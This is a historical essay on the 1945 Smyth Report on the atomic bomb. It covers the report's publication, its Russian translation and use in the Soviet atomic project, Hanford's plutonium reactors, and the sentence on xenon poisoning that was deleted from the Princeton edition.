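Because Britain was a partner in the project, Groves needed British as well as American agreement to publish. On 2 August 1945, four days before the bombing of Hiroshima, he, Conant and Tolman met Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. James Chadwick, who led the British scientific mission to the project, and Roger Makins of the British Embassy also attended. Groves and Conant spent much of the two-hour meeting assuring Stimson that the report would not give vital secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a member of Chadwick's mission, had already given the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb in June, but nobody at the meeting knew this.

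Chadwick had not read the report and could not understand why the Americans wanted to publish it. When he read it, he was alarmed. After Groves and Conant met him again, he changed his mind and wrote that the unusual nature of the project called for special treatment, and that such a report might be needed "to maintain security of the really essential facts". This was Groves's argument, and Chadwick may have found it convincing. But Wellerstein says that the British gave way under pressure, so Chadwick's letter is not strong evidence that an independent expert thought the report safe.

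Smyth later described the decision as weighing the public's understanding of what atomic energy meant for war, peace and politics against the time the report might save other countries in building weapons. How much that time mattered depended on how friendly those countries would be after the war. A physicist could help estimate the time saved, but judging future relations with Moscow was a job for politicians.

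Truman made the final decision. On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Stimson, Groves, Conant, Bush and others went to the White House and gave him the arguments for and against releasing the report. Bush recalled in his memoirs that Truman leaned back, looked up for a while and told them he was sorry that such decisions fell to him. After a pause, he ordered the report's release and ended the meeting.

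By then the Army had printed the lithoprint edition at the Pentagon and locked it in Groves's office. The usual figure is 1,000 copies, but Michael Zinman, a collector who commented on Graham's article, disputes it. He says Arnold Kramish told him there were three batches of 2,000, and that the 1,000 figure began as a bibliographer's guess. In either case, the first edition was small and went mainly to the press. Radio stations could use the report from 9 p.m. on 11 August, and newspapers could print it the next day.

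Smyth had meant to call the report *Atomic Bombs*, but the Army, worried about security, left those words off the printed cover and planned to add them with a rubber stamp just before release. In the rush, almost no copies got the stamp. That left only a long, clumsy subtitle beginning *A General Account of the Development of Methods*, and people called it the Smyth Report instead.

McGraw-Hill found the text dull and wanted a rewrite, but Smyth refused because he would have had to go through censorship again. Princeton University Press took it without a rewrite. Smyth asked for no royalties, and anyone could reproduce the text. The first copies reached bookstores on 10 September, and the first 60,000 soon sold out. The book was on The New York Times bestseller list from October until January, and Princeton eventually sold nearly 127,000 copies. About 8,000 went to people at Oak Ridge, many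 of whom could read for the first time what their plant had been for.

The US Government Printing Office and the British government's publisher, His Majesty's Stationery Office, also published the report. British officials were unhappy that Smyth had said so little about their country's part in the project, so they issued their own 40-page account. Princeton added it as an appendix in November 1945.

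The report briefly settled what people could say about the project, but scientists soon wanted more freedom to publish, and contractors wanted the Army to declassify the reports on their wartime work. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a wider policy. Tolman's committee, which included Oppenheimer, doubted that hiding scientific information could protect the country for long, but it accepted that some subjects would stay secret. Truman approved its proposals in March 1946. By the end of that year reviewers had declassified about 500 documents, according to OSTI, and many scientists outside the project thought this insignificant.

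### The dispute over the emphasis on physics

Chemists and metallurgists wrote Smyth angry letters for years, complaining with some justification that he had left them out of the official history. In August 1944, about 20% of the Los Alamos staff worked in the physics divisions, compared with 22% in chemistry and 28% in engineering and ordnance. Workers at Hanford used huge chemical processes to extract plutonium from used uranium, but the report included very little of this chemistry.

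Rebecca Press Schwartz, a historian who wrote her 2008 Princeton dissertation on the report, argues that it has distorted the public memory of the bomb. Later writers adopted its story, in which a few brilliant physicists did nearly everything. Schwartz says the report emphasized physics because Smyth had a physicist's idea of which science was interesting, and because officials thought basic physics was less likely to reveal critical secrets than chemistry or engineering.

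The historian of science Jimena Canales proposed a different motive in The Atlantic in 2017. She argued that officials played down chemistry because they did not want the public to associate the bomb with poison gas, which had been notorious since the First World War. She noted that Smyth and Conant had both worked on chemical weapons in that war, and that project scientists had sometimes discussed using radioactive materials as poisons.

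Wellerstein accepts these facts but has not seen this concern in any of the many surviving drafts of the report and letters about it. The timing also weakens Canales's argument. Groves did try hard to discredit stories of radiation sickness, but the Japanese reports that alarmed him came in late August 1945, and Smyth had finished the text by 31 July. Before Hiroshima, project leaders expected blast and fire to kill anyone close enough to get a fatal dose of radiation. When Wellerstein invited Canales to reply, she wrote only that she was now more convinced of her thesis.

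The security explanation is better supported, because the April letter shows Groves ordering the cuts and giving his reason. Wellerstein thinks historians have underrated the influence of the physicists themselves, who had started the project, held many of its top positions, and saw fission as what made this bomb different from every other weapon. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a physicist who wrote about what interested him most would have produced much the same report as one who followed the rules.

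Graham goes further and calls the report a successful misinformation campaign, intended to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. In her account, the physics was relatively simple, the real difficulties lay in the work Smyth left out, and few readers noticed the omission. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, objected in a reply printed below her article. He wrote that the information in the report was accurate and that its purpose was to show project workers and journalists what was still secret.

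Von Hippel has the better case. Groves did hope that publishing some facts would keep others secret, but he wasn't trying to mislead foreign scientists. On 2 August he and Conant defended the report to Stimson as harmless, which would have been easier if they could have presented it as a trap for the Soviets. Smyth also warned readers in the preface, reproduced by the Atomic Archive, that secrecy had affected "both the detailed content and general emphasis". American readers still got a distorted idea of who had built the bomb. Foreign physicists had more reason to notice the gaps, and von Hippel writes that countries trying to build a bomb found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves.

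## The Russian edition and its readers

### Translation and printing

The Soviet Union had typeset the Smyth Report in Russian by mid-November 1945, three months after the Americans released it. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* gives this date and a print run of about 30,000 copies. Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun* (1995) dates publication to 30 January 1946. A catalogue record of the book, Smyth's *Atomnaya energiya dlya voennykh tselei* (1946), confirms the year and lists the publisher as the state railway transport publishing house in Moscow. Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who read a copy in a labor camp, remembered it coming out in the spring, perhaps because copies spread slowly.

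The translators worked quickly. Their subtitle follows the Princeton edition in calling the book the official report on the development of the atomic bomb, and that edition reached American bookstores only on 10 September. If they waited for it, they translated, edited and typeset more than 250 pages in about nine weeks. They may have started earlier from the lithoprint edition, since Kramish, who compared the texts in 1948, found signs that they had used both. The Russian edition was published two and a half months after typesetting.

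It is less clear who ordered the translation. Beria is the obvious candidate because he ran both the atomic project and atomic espionage, but this is an inference from his powers. A signed order would be better evidence.

The translator is almost as obscure. A picture caption in *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»*, a post on a Russian blog, credits the translation to a G.M. Ivanov. A Lieutenant Colonel Ivanov attended a dinner that autumn with officers of the secret police department that translated stolen American papers, but Ivanov is one of the most common Russian surnames, and nothing else connects him to G.M. Ivanov.

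We can only guess why a railway publisher was chosen. It can't have been much of a disguise, because the words "atomic energy" were in the title. A technical press with paper, printing capacity and customers among engineers would have been practical for a rushed job, but there is no direct evidence that this was the reason.

### Who could see the intelligence

For most people in the Soviet project, the translation was the only detailed account of the American work they could read. Only Beria and Kurchatov had access to all the intelligence, according to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a discussion of the historian Michael Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*.

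With Pervukhin's authorization, Kurchatov could show some of the documents to the deputies who ran particular branches of the work, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. He needed their help because a nuclear physicist could not judge papers on metallurgy or chemical engineering alone. The book names four of the scientists who were well informed about Western progress: Khariton, Isaak Kikoin (gaseous diffusion), Lev Artsimovich (electromagnetic separation) and Andrei Bochvar (plutonium metal).

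In his memoir *Operation "Interrogation of Niels Bohr"* (1994), the Moscow University physicist Yakov Terletsky described how the secret police handled these documents. He dictated the memoir in the early 1970s from short notebook entries. In September 1945 he joined Department S, a new office of the NKVD, the secret police. The department held about 10,000 pages of secret reports, mostly American. They were photocopies of typescripts with the authors' names erased. Most of the translators knew no physics, so Terletsky and a colleague corrected the translations and wrote short summaries.

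On the evening of 15 October they presented the first batch to the project's Technical Council. The meeting was less than a third of a kilometer away, but they went by car, escorted by a captain with a cocked pistol in his coat pocket. The NKVD concealed the origin of its information even from some members of the council, so Terletsky had orders to describe the papers as materials from "Bureau No. 2" and to let the council think it belonged to the civilian government. When members asked what the bureau was, the chairman, Boris Vannikov, tactfully cut off the questions. The council then recommended which scientists should receive each paper.

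Terletsky himself had known very little two and a half weeks earlier. When a colonel briefed him on 27 September, plutonium and the reactors that produce it were new to him and, he wrote, to most other physicists. By then the Smyth Report, which explains both, had been public for more than six weeks.

Terletsky belonged to a group of university physicists at odds with the Academy of Sciences physicists around Kurchatov, and he wanted to show how much Kurchatov's team owed to spies. But he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own ignorance. His account suggests that the English text had reached few Soviet physicists by late September, at least outside the project. He also thought that Soviet scientists' English was far from perfect, which would have limited the use of any copies that arrived.

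Secrecy was just as strict in the factories. In May 1949 a chemist from Sverdlovsk went to work for four months at Chelyabinsk-40, the plutonium works in the Urals. He described the visit in a 1999 memoir on Tomsk Polytechnic University's website. To reach his laboratory, he had to pass three armed checkpoints and undress for a search. Guards sorted the researchers by floor and section, so people in neighboring rooms did not know what the others were doing.

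The chemist once asked Alexander Vinogradov, the academician in charge, whether he could look at a colleague's method for measuring uranium in samples. Vinogradov refused. Another colleague warned the chemist that such curiosity could get him labeled a spy, and advised him to think only about getting out alive. The chemist had brought a textbook on chemical analysis and studied that in the evenings. Reading published books was one of the few safe ways to learn anything there.

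### The book as a primer

The project needed far more people than the NKVD would have cleared to read stolen documents. Hundreds of institutes, design bureaus and factories eventually worked for it, and most of their staff had no background in nuclear physics. Even physicists could be badly informed. When Terletsky read the news of Hiroshima in the university's physics library, a well-known professor beside him smiled and said it was probably disinformation. An army unit invited Terletsky to explain how the bomb worked, but the talk never took place.

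The print run of 30,000 was much larger than a few laboratories needed. Holloway reports that many of the project's scientists and engineers received copies, and that Soviet researchers consulted the report in several cases when they ran into a technical obstacle. Sokhina also remarked that the report had helped the chemists at the plutonium works. There is therefore good evidence that the project's staff read and used the book.

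There is less evidence that anyone planned the Russian edition as a training manual, or that new recruits had to read it. It would have suited that purpose, because Smyth had written for engineers and scientists outside nuclear physics. A factory manager with orders to make extremely pure graphite could learn that impurities absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. He could also see how his product fitted into a larger plan, which his superiors might not have been free to explain. Any good general account would have had these advantages, even if it contained nothing new to Kurchatov.

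For this reason, the report's effect on the project's leaders should be considered separately from its effect on everyone else. In their symposium contribution, Schweber and Wellerstein write that the Soviets learned from the report "exactly what scope and general direction" a successful program would need. This claim is too strong for Kurchatov, who had settled on his main lines of work months before the report came out, but more convincing for what the engineers and officials who joined after August could learn. Another contributor, Barton Bernstein, more cautiously says it remains unclear exactly how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb, or how.

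### The book as cover for espionage

The Smyth Report may also have helped Soviet managers use stolen information without revealing that it was stolen. Kurchatov had known since 1943, for instance, that Western physicists preferred diffusion for separating uranium-235, but he could not tell most engineers how he knew. Once the Russian edition was out, he could cite Smyth's chapter on gaseous diffusion to give them a reason to accept the decision without putting the spies at greater risk.

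The NKVD certainly needed this kind of cover, as the invention of "Bureau No. 2" shows. The book and the intelligence also overlapped considerably, at least on the general methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium. However, there is no direct evidence that the book was used as cover. The best proof would be an instruction to cite Smyth in place of a secret source, or a technical paper that credited him with something its author had demonstrably learned from a spy. Without such a document, the book's use as cover is a reasonable inference from the circumstances.

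The Smyth Report could provide cover only for facts it included. In 1947 the physicist Lev Altshuler asked Khariton why the first Soviet bomb would use a less efficient arrangement than one he and Zeldovich had already considered. Khariton answered evasively because he could not say that the design came from American documents. The report could not provide cover for the design because the censors had cut implosion from it. *Unread Pages*, an anonymous Russian article in Military Review on the history of the project, takes the story of this exchange from a 2011 collection of documents and memoirs about Altshuler.

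The book also helped the Soviets check what their spies had sent. Soviet officials could never be sure that a stolen paper was genuine, and Ethan Pollock, another contributor to the symposium, writes that such data had value only when experts combined them with open sources. An official American book was an obvious source for comparison. The Soviets did not simply trust it either, and that November they asked the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about the American project. Agreement between Smyth and the spies was good evidence against a forgery by someone outside the American government. It was weaker evidence against a deception by that government, which could have planted the same false statement in both.

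The overlap makes veterans' recollections of the book hard to interpret. An engineer who remembered learning about gaseous diffusion from Smyth may have done so, even though the project's leaders had known about it for years. If managers did use the book as cover, some people who later credited it were repeating in good faith what their superiors had told them. Praise from the middle ranks of the project is therefore good evidence that people read the report, but it does little to show that the report gave the program new information.

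### Solzhenitsyn's lecture in Cell 75

At least one copy went well beyond the project. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the Soviet labor camps, Solzhenitsyn describes arriving at Moscow's Butyrskaya prison in the summer of 1946. A prisoner introduced himself as Professor Timofeyev-Ressovsky, president of the Scientific and Technical Society of Cell 75, which met every day. He asked Solzhenitsyn to give a scientific report.

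Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, as historians usually spell his name, was a leading geneticist and an expert on the biological effects of radiation. He had moved to Germany before the Nazis came to power, and the Soviet authorities arrested him there after the war. Solzhenitsyn had studied mathematics and was not a physicist, though he had put "nuclear physicist" on his camp registration card on a whim. But in a labor camp he had recently spent two nights with a copy of the Smyth Report that somebody had brought in from outside, so he offered to talk about that.

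About ten prisoners came to listen. Solzhenitsyn drew on an empty cigarette pack with a forbidden piece of pencil lead. He had forgotten some of the book and not understood other parts. Timofeev-Ressovsky, who had been in prison for a year and knew nothing about the bomb, took the pencil from him and filled in several gaps. Solzhenitsyn wrote that Timofeev-Ressovsky did this as confidently as if he had worked at Los Alamos.

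Historians treat *The Gulag Archipelago* with caution. Solzhenitsyn wrote it years later, largely from memory and from what other prisoners told him, and he shaped his material for literary effect. He may have misremembered or embellished the dialogue and the cigarette pack. His central claim, that a copy circulated in a camp within months of publication, is easier to believe because 30,000 copies were printed and the date he gives for the book is about right.

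If the story is accurate, the authorities did not keep the Russian edition within the atomic project, or did not try very hard. In the story, Timofeev-Ressovsky worked out missing steps from a layman's summary, as Smyth's censors had assumed competent scientists would. But he was filling gaps in general physics, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone in Cell 75 could have designed a diffusion barrier.

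### Beria's unpublished history

The Soviet government printed 30,000 copies of the American history of the bomb but never published its own, although Beria had one prepared. *Unread Pages* reports that the staff of the Special Committee drafted it in 1952 and 1953 with help from nuclear industry specialists, and that Beria directed and edited the work. It was meant to be published openly as a collection on how the Soviet Union had mastered atomic energy. The drafts ran to more than a hundred pages and first appeared in print in 2005, in *The Atomic Project of the USSR* (vol. 2, book 5), a Russian series of archival documents.

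Military Review calls the collection a Russian counterpart to Smyth's report, but the collection's plan was much more political. Judging by the titles, only the first of the eleven chapters was meant to explain atomic energy. Three others were about the Americans and their allies: one on the bomb as a weapon of "American imperialists", one on Western forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get it, and one on how the 1949 test had proved those forecasts wrong. Others dealt with the organization of the project, its main technical tasks and the use of atomic energy in the economy.

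The authors liked to quote predictions that had proved wrong. They cited Groves's statement in 1945 that another country would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, and two American specialists who thought that Soviet industry could make locomotives but not precision instruments. The Groves quotation was selective, because his estimates that autumn varied a good deal, and Bernstein notes that one was as low as five years.

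*History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* likewise treats the Smyth Report's publication as a sign that the Americans did not expect a Soviet bomb within ten years. Groves may have been that confident, but Stimson had needed reassurance.

In the passages that Military Review quotes, the authors credited the Soviet success to Stalin's plan and to a school of physics that existed before the war. They argued that Soviet scientists had held the keys to atomic energy by 1941. None of these passages mentions espionage, which is to be expected in a book meant for the public. The collection is therefore a poor guide to where the project got its information, even though its authors had access to the files.

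The drafts were more open about people, naming dozens of scientists, engineers and managers whose work was still secret. The Soviet public did not hear about some of them for decades. Schweber and Wellerstein report Gordin's view that Stalin's government had not planned to announce the 1949 test and did not officially confirm it until 1951. If so, Beria's collection was a considerable change of policy.

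The introduction is dated 15 June 1953. Beria's colleagues arrested him on 26 June, and the project was dropped. Military Review, which is favorable to Beria, suggests that his successors kept the work secret partly because they did not want people to talk about him. The timing points to his arrest as the cause, but by the article's count the drafts mentioned him only three times, and an editor could have removed his name in a few minutes. His successors may have had less interest in publicity or more respect for secrecy. Even in the late 1950s, weapons scientists who became Heroes of Socialist Labor received certificates with no photograph, only a stamp stating that the document was valid without one.

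## Plutonium reactors and the deleted sentence on poisoning

Smyth wrote more fully about plutonium production than about any other part of the bomb project. In chapter VI, which the Atomic Archive reproduces, he said he chose what to cover at length by weighing general interest against military security. Both were reasons to cover the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago in detail. The laboratory developed the reactors, and Smyth had been an associate director there. Chapters VI to VIII follow its work from early 1942, when almost no uranium metal existed, to the summer of 1945, when three large reactors were running at Hanford. A Soviet engineer who read these chapters in 1946 could learn most of the main choices the Americans had made, and often the reasons for them.

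### What a reader could learn

The Americans considered graphite, heavy water and beryllium as moderators, and chose graphite because they could get it. Heavy water slows neutrons better and absorbs fewer of them, but no large quantity would be available for months or years. Beryllium was almost as scarce and seemed less useful. American industry already made a great deal of graphite, so the only problems were purity and priority for the orders. By the middle of 1942, manufacturers were supplying graphite that absorbed about 20% fewer neutrons than standard commercial graphite.

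Smyth also showed how much purity mattered. Commercial uranium oxide with 2 to 5% impurities gave a multiplication factor k of about 0.87 in a test assembly. A better grade, with less than 1% impurities, raised it to about 0.98. The Mallinckrodt Chemical Works in St. Louis then purified the oxide further by extracting the uranium with ether. In July 1942 the Chicago physicists tested an assembly made with this oxide and calculated that k would be 1.007, the first value above 1, in an assembly so large that no neutrons would escape. Readers could learn from this that even the better commercial grade was not pure enough, and that ether extraction could purify it further.

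In chapter VIII Smyth explained how to calculate k by following one generation of neutrons through the reactor:

k = ε p f η

Here ε is the small gain from fast neutrons that split uranium-238 before they slow down, and p is the chance that a neutron slows down without uranium-238 capturing it. The factor f is the share of slow neutrons absorbed by the uranium rather than by the graphite, pipes or impurities, and η is the number of new neutrons produced for each slow neutron that the uranium absorbs. The chapter gives no values for the four factors, so a designer still had to measure or calculate them. Soviet nuclear physicists probably learned little from the formula, but it would have been useful to an engineer new to the subject.

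Choosing a coolant was harder. In November 1942 the laboratory ranked the possible designs in a list reproduced by the Atomic Archive. It put a graphite reactor cooled by helium first, one cooled by water second, and one cooled by molten bismuth third. It ranked reactors with heavy water or enriched uranium lower because neither material was available.

DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran Hanford, at first accepted helium cooling but then switched to water. Smyth gave the reasons in chapter VII, also in the Atomic Archive. High-pressure helium might leak and carry out radioactive impurities, the plant would need a lot of helium and large blowers that were hard to get quickly, and loading the uranium would be difficult. But water made the reactor more complicated and could corrode it. Smyth added that there was now "general agreement that water cooling was the wise choice". This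 verdict may have been more useful than the arguments to another country choosing a design.

The uranium would have reacted with the water and released radioactive material, so DuPont had to seal every piece in a metal jacket that conducted heat well and absorbed few neutrons. Smyth listed seven metals that absorbed few enough neutrons for use as cooling pipes and explained why only aluminum seemed practical. The jackets were also made of aluminum. Sealing them was so difficult that Smyth said he could judge progress on his visits to Chicago by the "atmosphere of gloom or joy". A few weeks before the uranium was to be loaded, nobody was sure that any sealing method would work.

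By the summer of 1945 all three reactors were running at their designed power, and no jacket had failed. According to chapter VIII in the Atomic Archive, DuPont began building the first reactor on 7 June 1943 and started it in September 1944. Readers therefore learned that a full-scale plant was possible and that the first reactor had taken about fifteen months to build.

Soviet readers also learned that two problems the Americans had feared, film building up in the water tubes and radiation disrupting the chemical separation, had not caused serious trouble. Smyth thought a large share of the research done between the end of 1942 and the end of 1944 would never be used for its original purpose. A country starting later could hope to skip some of this work, but it would have to trust an American account of what was unnecessary.

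### What the chapters left out

Smyth would not give the scale of production, writing only that it was "very large", but his other figures narrowed it down. He wrote that making a gram of plutonium a day would generate 500 to 1,500 kilowatts, and that the project needed between a kilogram a month and a kilogram a day.

A physicist could check the first figure. One fission releases about 200 million electron volts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, and a gram of plutonium contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ atoms. If each fission leads to one new plutonium atom, producing a gram a day takes about 930 kilowatts, near the middle of Smyth's range. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* gives the designed power of each Hanford reactor as 250,000 kilowatts. By Smyth's conversion, three reactors would make between 0.5 and 1.5 kilograms a day, around the top of the range he published. The exact production rate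 would have helped someone estimate how many bombs the United States could make, but would have been little help in building a reactor.

The chapters also leave out the size of the Hanford reactors, the amount of uranium in them, and the number and spacing of their fuel tubes, omissions that mattered more to engineers. Each reactor had 1,200 tons of graphite, 200 tons of uranium and 2,004 aluminum tubes. Pumps drove 30,000 gallons of water a minute through the tubes.

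Smyth mentioned a "minor but apparently important" final change to the sealing process but did not describe it. Workers had started putting the uranium into its jacket by hand while holding both submerged in a bath of molten aluminum and silicon. A reader of the report would know that this step was difficult and that somebody had solved it, but would still have to find a solution.

Smyth explained that chemists extracted plutonium by making it settle out of solution along with "a certain compound", then changing the plutonium's chemical state so that it stayed dissolved while impurities settled out. Repeating these steps removed the fission products. He did not name the compound, which was bismuth phosphate. He did say that the Americans had compared four types of separation and built the plant around this one. A Soviet chemist therefore knew which type had worked but had to find a suitable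 compound by other means.

Some problems became known too late to be included in the report. Smyth wrote that neutrons changed the elasticity and heat conductivity of graphite. By early 1946 the Hanford operators also knew that neutrons made it swell, bending the fuel tubes. In March they shut down the first reactor and kept it in reserve so that all three would not wear out at once.

### What Kurchatov knew and what the Soviets built

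Kurchatov had already connected reactors with plutonium in his memoranda of March 1943. By July of that year he had assessed more intelligence on American reactor research, and Laboratory No. 2 was working on a graphite reactor. Holloway writes in his review of *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* that intelligence gave Kurchatov "a clear grasp of the progress the US was making". He therefore did not learn from the Smyth Report that graphite was a promising moderator or that a reactor could make plutonium.

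But Kurchatov could not have learned from mid-1943 intelligence how Hanford turned out. DuPont had only started building the first reactor that June, and nobody yet knew whether water cooling would work at full scale or whether the jackets would hold. In September 1944, having just studied 3,000 more pages, he wrote to Beria of the "colossal development of this work abroad" (Wilson Center translation). Hanford's first reactor started that month, so only later intelligence could have covered its performance. The Soviets may well have received some before August 1945.

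The Soviet production reactor that started in the Urals in June 1948 followed the same general plan as Hanford. It used natural uranium in aluminum jackets, graphite as moderator and ordinary water as coolant. The resemblance does not show where the plan came from, since either spies or the Smyth Report could have supplied it, and Soviet engineers could have made some of the same choices for the same reasons. A dated design document explaining why they chose water over helium would be better evidence.

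The Soviets also departed from the American layout. Smyth described the smaller reactor at Clinton, the Oak Ridge site, as a graphite cube with horizontal channels. Operators pushed the used uranium out at the back. The Hanford reactors also had horizontal tubes. Nikolai Dollezhal, the engineer who designed the Urals reactor, made the channels vertical so that used fuel could drop out at the bottom. He had to work out the loading, cooling and supports for vertical channels, which no American drawing would have shown. The Urals reactor was also smaller than those at Hanford, and was designed for 100,000 kilowatts.

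The Soviets had been working on heavy water before the Smyth Report appeared, and they went on to build heavy-water reactors although the Americans had given up the idea of a heavy-water production plant. Smyth, who had been in charge of the American heavy-water study in 1943, reported that producing enough for a fair-sized plutonium reactor would have taken two years. The Americans built only a small experimental reactor, which worked better than expected and started a chain reaction when the tank was three-fifths full. Smyth also reported that in late 1942 heavy water had looked better than graphite for eventual full-scale use. The American decision had depended on a wartime shortage, so it was a poor guide for a country planning several years ahead.

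Holloway says *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* describes the Urals reactor's start-up problems in some detail. Whatever the designers had learned from Smyth and the spies, they still had to get an unfamiliar machine to work. One problem they could expect in any large reactor was poisoning, which had stopped the first Hanford reactor within two days.

### How xenon poisons a reactor

Some fragments left over from fission absorb neutrons that would otherwise keep the chain reaction going. Xenon-135 is by far the most troublesome because it is thousands of times more likely than uranium-235 to absorb a slow neutron. A little of it comes directly from fission, but most forms when another fragment, iodine-135, decays with a half-life of 6.6 hours. A reactor can therefore start normally and lose power hours later.

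Xenon-135 disappears in two ways. Left alone, half of it decays in about nine hours into a form of cesium that does little harm. If it absorbs a neutron first, it turns into xenon-136, which is also fairly harmless, but the chain reaction has lost that neutron. Once a reactor has run steadily for a day or two, the number of neutrons lost to xenon per fission is about

0.064 × σφ / (λ + σφ)

Each fission eventually produces an average of 0.064 xenon-135 atoms. The flux, φ, is the number of neutrons that pass through a square centimeter each second. The cross section, σ, measures how readily xenon-135 absorbs neutrons and is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ square centimeters. The decay rate, λ, is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per second. The fraction is the share of xenon atoms that absorb a neutron before they decay.

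| Flux φ (neutrons per cm² per second) | Share of xenon-135 that absorbs a neutron | Neutrons lost per fission |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 0.00008 |
| 10¹² | 11% | 0.007 |
| 10¹³ | 55% | 0.035 |
| 10¹⁴ | 93% | 0.059 |

At a flux of 10¹⁰, nearly all the xenon decays before it can absorb a neutron, and the loss of neutrons is too small to notice. At 10¹³, more than half of the xenon absorbs a neutron, and the reactor loses about 0.035 neutrons per fission. That is roughly 1.4% of the 2.5 or so neutrons each fission produces, and k falls by about the same proportion. A natural-uranium reactor has very little margin for such a loss. In the first Chicago assembly with k above 1, it would have lowered k from 1.007 to about 0.993, too low to sustain a chain reaction. In Smyth's formula, xenon lowers f because it absorbs slow neutrons that the uranium would otherwise absorb.

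The earlier American reactors ran at too low a neutron flux to show xenon poisoning clearly. The first one, in Chicago, never ran above 200 watts. The Clinton reactor, which had 1,248 fuel channels, reached 1,800 kilowatts in May 1944. Each Hanford reactor had fewer than twice as many channels but was designed for almost 140 times that power. In the experiments on which they based the design, the physicists had carefully measured the uranium, graphite and aluminum but missed xenon-135 because so little of it was present.

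The first Soviet reactor, F-1, could not have given much warning of xenon poisoning either, because it had no cooling system for sustained high power. Kurchatov's team built it to achieve and study a chain reaction. Without outside information, a strong xenon effect might have surprised the engineers in the Urals in 1948, as it did those at Hanford in 1944.

### The shutdown at Hanford

Fermi put the first piece of uranium into the Hanford reactor on 13 September 1944. Loading and measurements took two weeks. According to a history by the US Department of Energy, the reactor ran from just after midnight until about 3 a.m. on 27 September at a higher power than any previous chain reaction, though at only a fraction of its design power. Then the power began to fall, and it kept falling until the reaction stopped on the evening of the 28th. By the next morning the reaction had started again,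 and the power climbed back to the previous day's level before falling a second time.

The overnight recovery pointed to a radioactive substance that decayed, since a water leak or a permanent impurity would not have gone away. Crawford Greenewalt, an engineer at DuPont, plotted the readings and recognized a pattern of radioactive decay. The physicist John Wheeler suggested that radioactive iodine was turning into xenon that absorbed neutrons, and Fermi's calculations confirmed it, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*.

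The reactor needed more uranium. With 901 of its tubes loaded, it could run steadily at only about 3,000 kilowatts, just over 1% of its design power. Loading more tubes enlarged the active part of the reactor, so a smaller share of the neutrons escaped and more were available to make up for those lost to xenon. The physicists predicted that with all 2,004 tubes loaded, the reactor could run at more than 200,000 kilowatts.

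The reactor had those extra tubes because DuPont's engineers had been cautious. In the letter *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, Bankoff (2004), an engineer who had worked on the project, credits Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design team. The physicists' calculations called for about 1,500 channels, and Worthington added a margin of about a third, which was normal practice in chemical engineering. Some scientists had complained that DuPont was being too careful. Bankoff recalls that the power finally leveled out with around 1,950 channels in use, which left almost none to spare. If the reactor had been built with only 1,500, the engineers could not easily have added more, because it was already enclosed in thick shielding.

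The reactor could run at high power only after it had enough fuel to offset the neutrons lost to xenon. Raising the power could not have solved the problem by itself, because the loss increases with the flux, towards a limit of 0.064 neutrons per fission (see the table). Some accounts leave out the tubes. *Reactor Operations*, for example, says that scientists solved the problem by increasing the power enough to overwhelm the xenon.

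The operators removed the first batch of used uranium on Christmas Day 1944, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945. Operators could overcome xenon poisoning, after a delay, if their reactor had enough spare capacity. Otherwise the reactor might have needed rebuilding, so an early warning could have been very valuable to a designer who had left too small a margin.

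### The sentence and its deletion

The lithoprint edition of August 1945 included a warning about reactor poisoning. In paragraph 8.15, Smyth explained that fission products can lower k, the multiplication factor, and that physicists call this poisoning. He then wrote that, despite much preliminary study, one such effect had surprised the Americans and "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles". Wellerstein prints the full sentence on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Groves had considered poisoning a borderline case when Smyth was applying the release rules. The Princeton edition, published in September 1945, omits the sentence and ends the paragraph with the definition of poisoning.

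The sentence revealed that poisoning had been much worse in a large reactor than the Americans had expected, even after they had looked for it. A designer who took this seriously would leave more spare capacity and measure the fission products more carefully. The sentence did not name xenon or iodine, or say how quickly the effect appeared, how strong it was or how DuPont had dealt with it. It ended by referring to a later account, but the rest of the chapter in the Princeton edition contains none. Perhaps the censors had already removed a longer passage and forgotten the reference to it.

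Even without the deleted sentence, the Princeton edition still defined poisoning. Chapter VII explained that fission products with large neutron absorption "tend to stop the reaction", and it listed "pile poisoning" among the subjects the Chicago laboratory had planned to study in 1943. The chapter also mentioned radioactive xenon and iodine, but only as gases that escaped when chemists dissolved the used uranium. Nothing in that passage showed that one of them had shut down a reactor at Hanford. Readers could therefore learn that poisoning was possible, but not that it had almost made the Hanford reactors fail.

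The Russian edition includes the deleted sentence, along with the promise to return to the subject. Wellerstein calls it word-for-word, but the Russian is slightly different. It says that the effect almost forced a suspension of work at Hanford, which puts the problem in the past and makes it sound more like a particular incident. The Russian wording is, if anything, closer to what happened.

### Kramish's inference

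Kramish noticed the sentence when he reviewed the Russian edition for American officials. In a letter of 18 September 1948, which Wellerstein quotes, he concluded that somebody in the Soviet Union with technical training had gone through the report "in great detail". He wrote that the information about poisoning "most certainly has been compromised", and he thought it very unlikely that the Soviets had missed the other references American officials hoped they would overlook.

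The Russian edition named the Princeton edition as its main source, and other details of the text supported this. Because the Princeton edition lacked the sentence, Kramish reasoned that the translators must have had another edition and compared the two. If so, deleting the sentence may have drawn attention to it.

However, a reader who commented on Wellerstein's post checked several copies of the report and found the sentence in the British edition, published by His Majesty's Stationery Office in 1945, and in a 1947 reprint by the US Government Printing Office. The reprint came too late to be a source for the Russian translation, published in January 1946, but the translators could have found the sentence in the British edition rather than in one of the scarce lithoprint copies.

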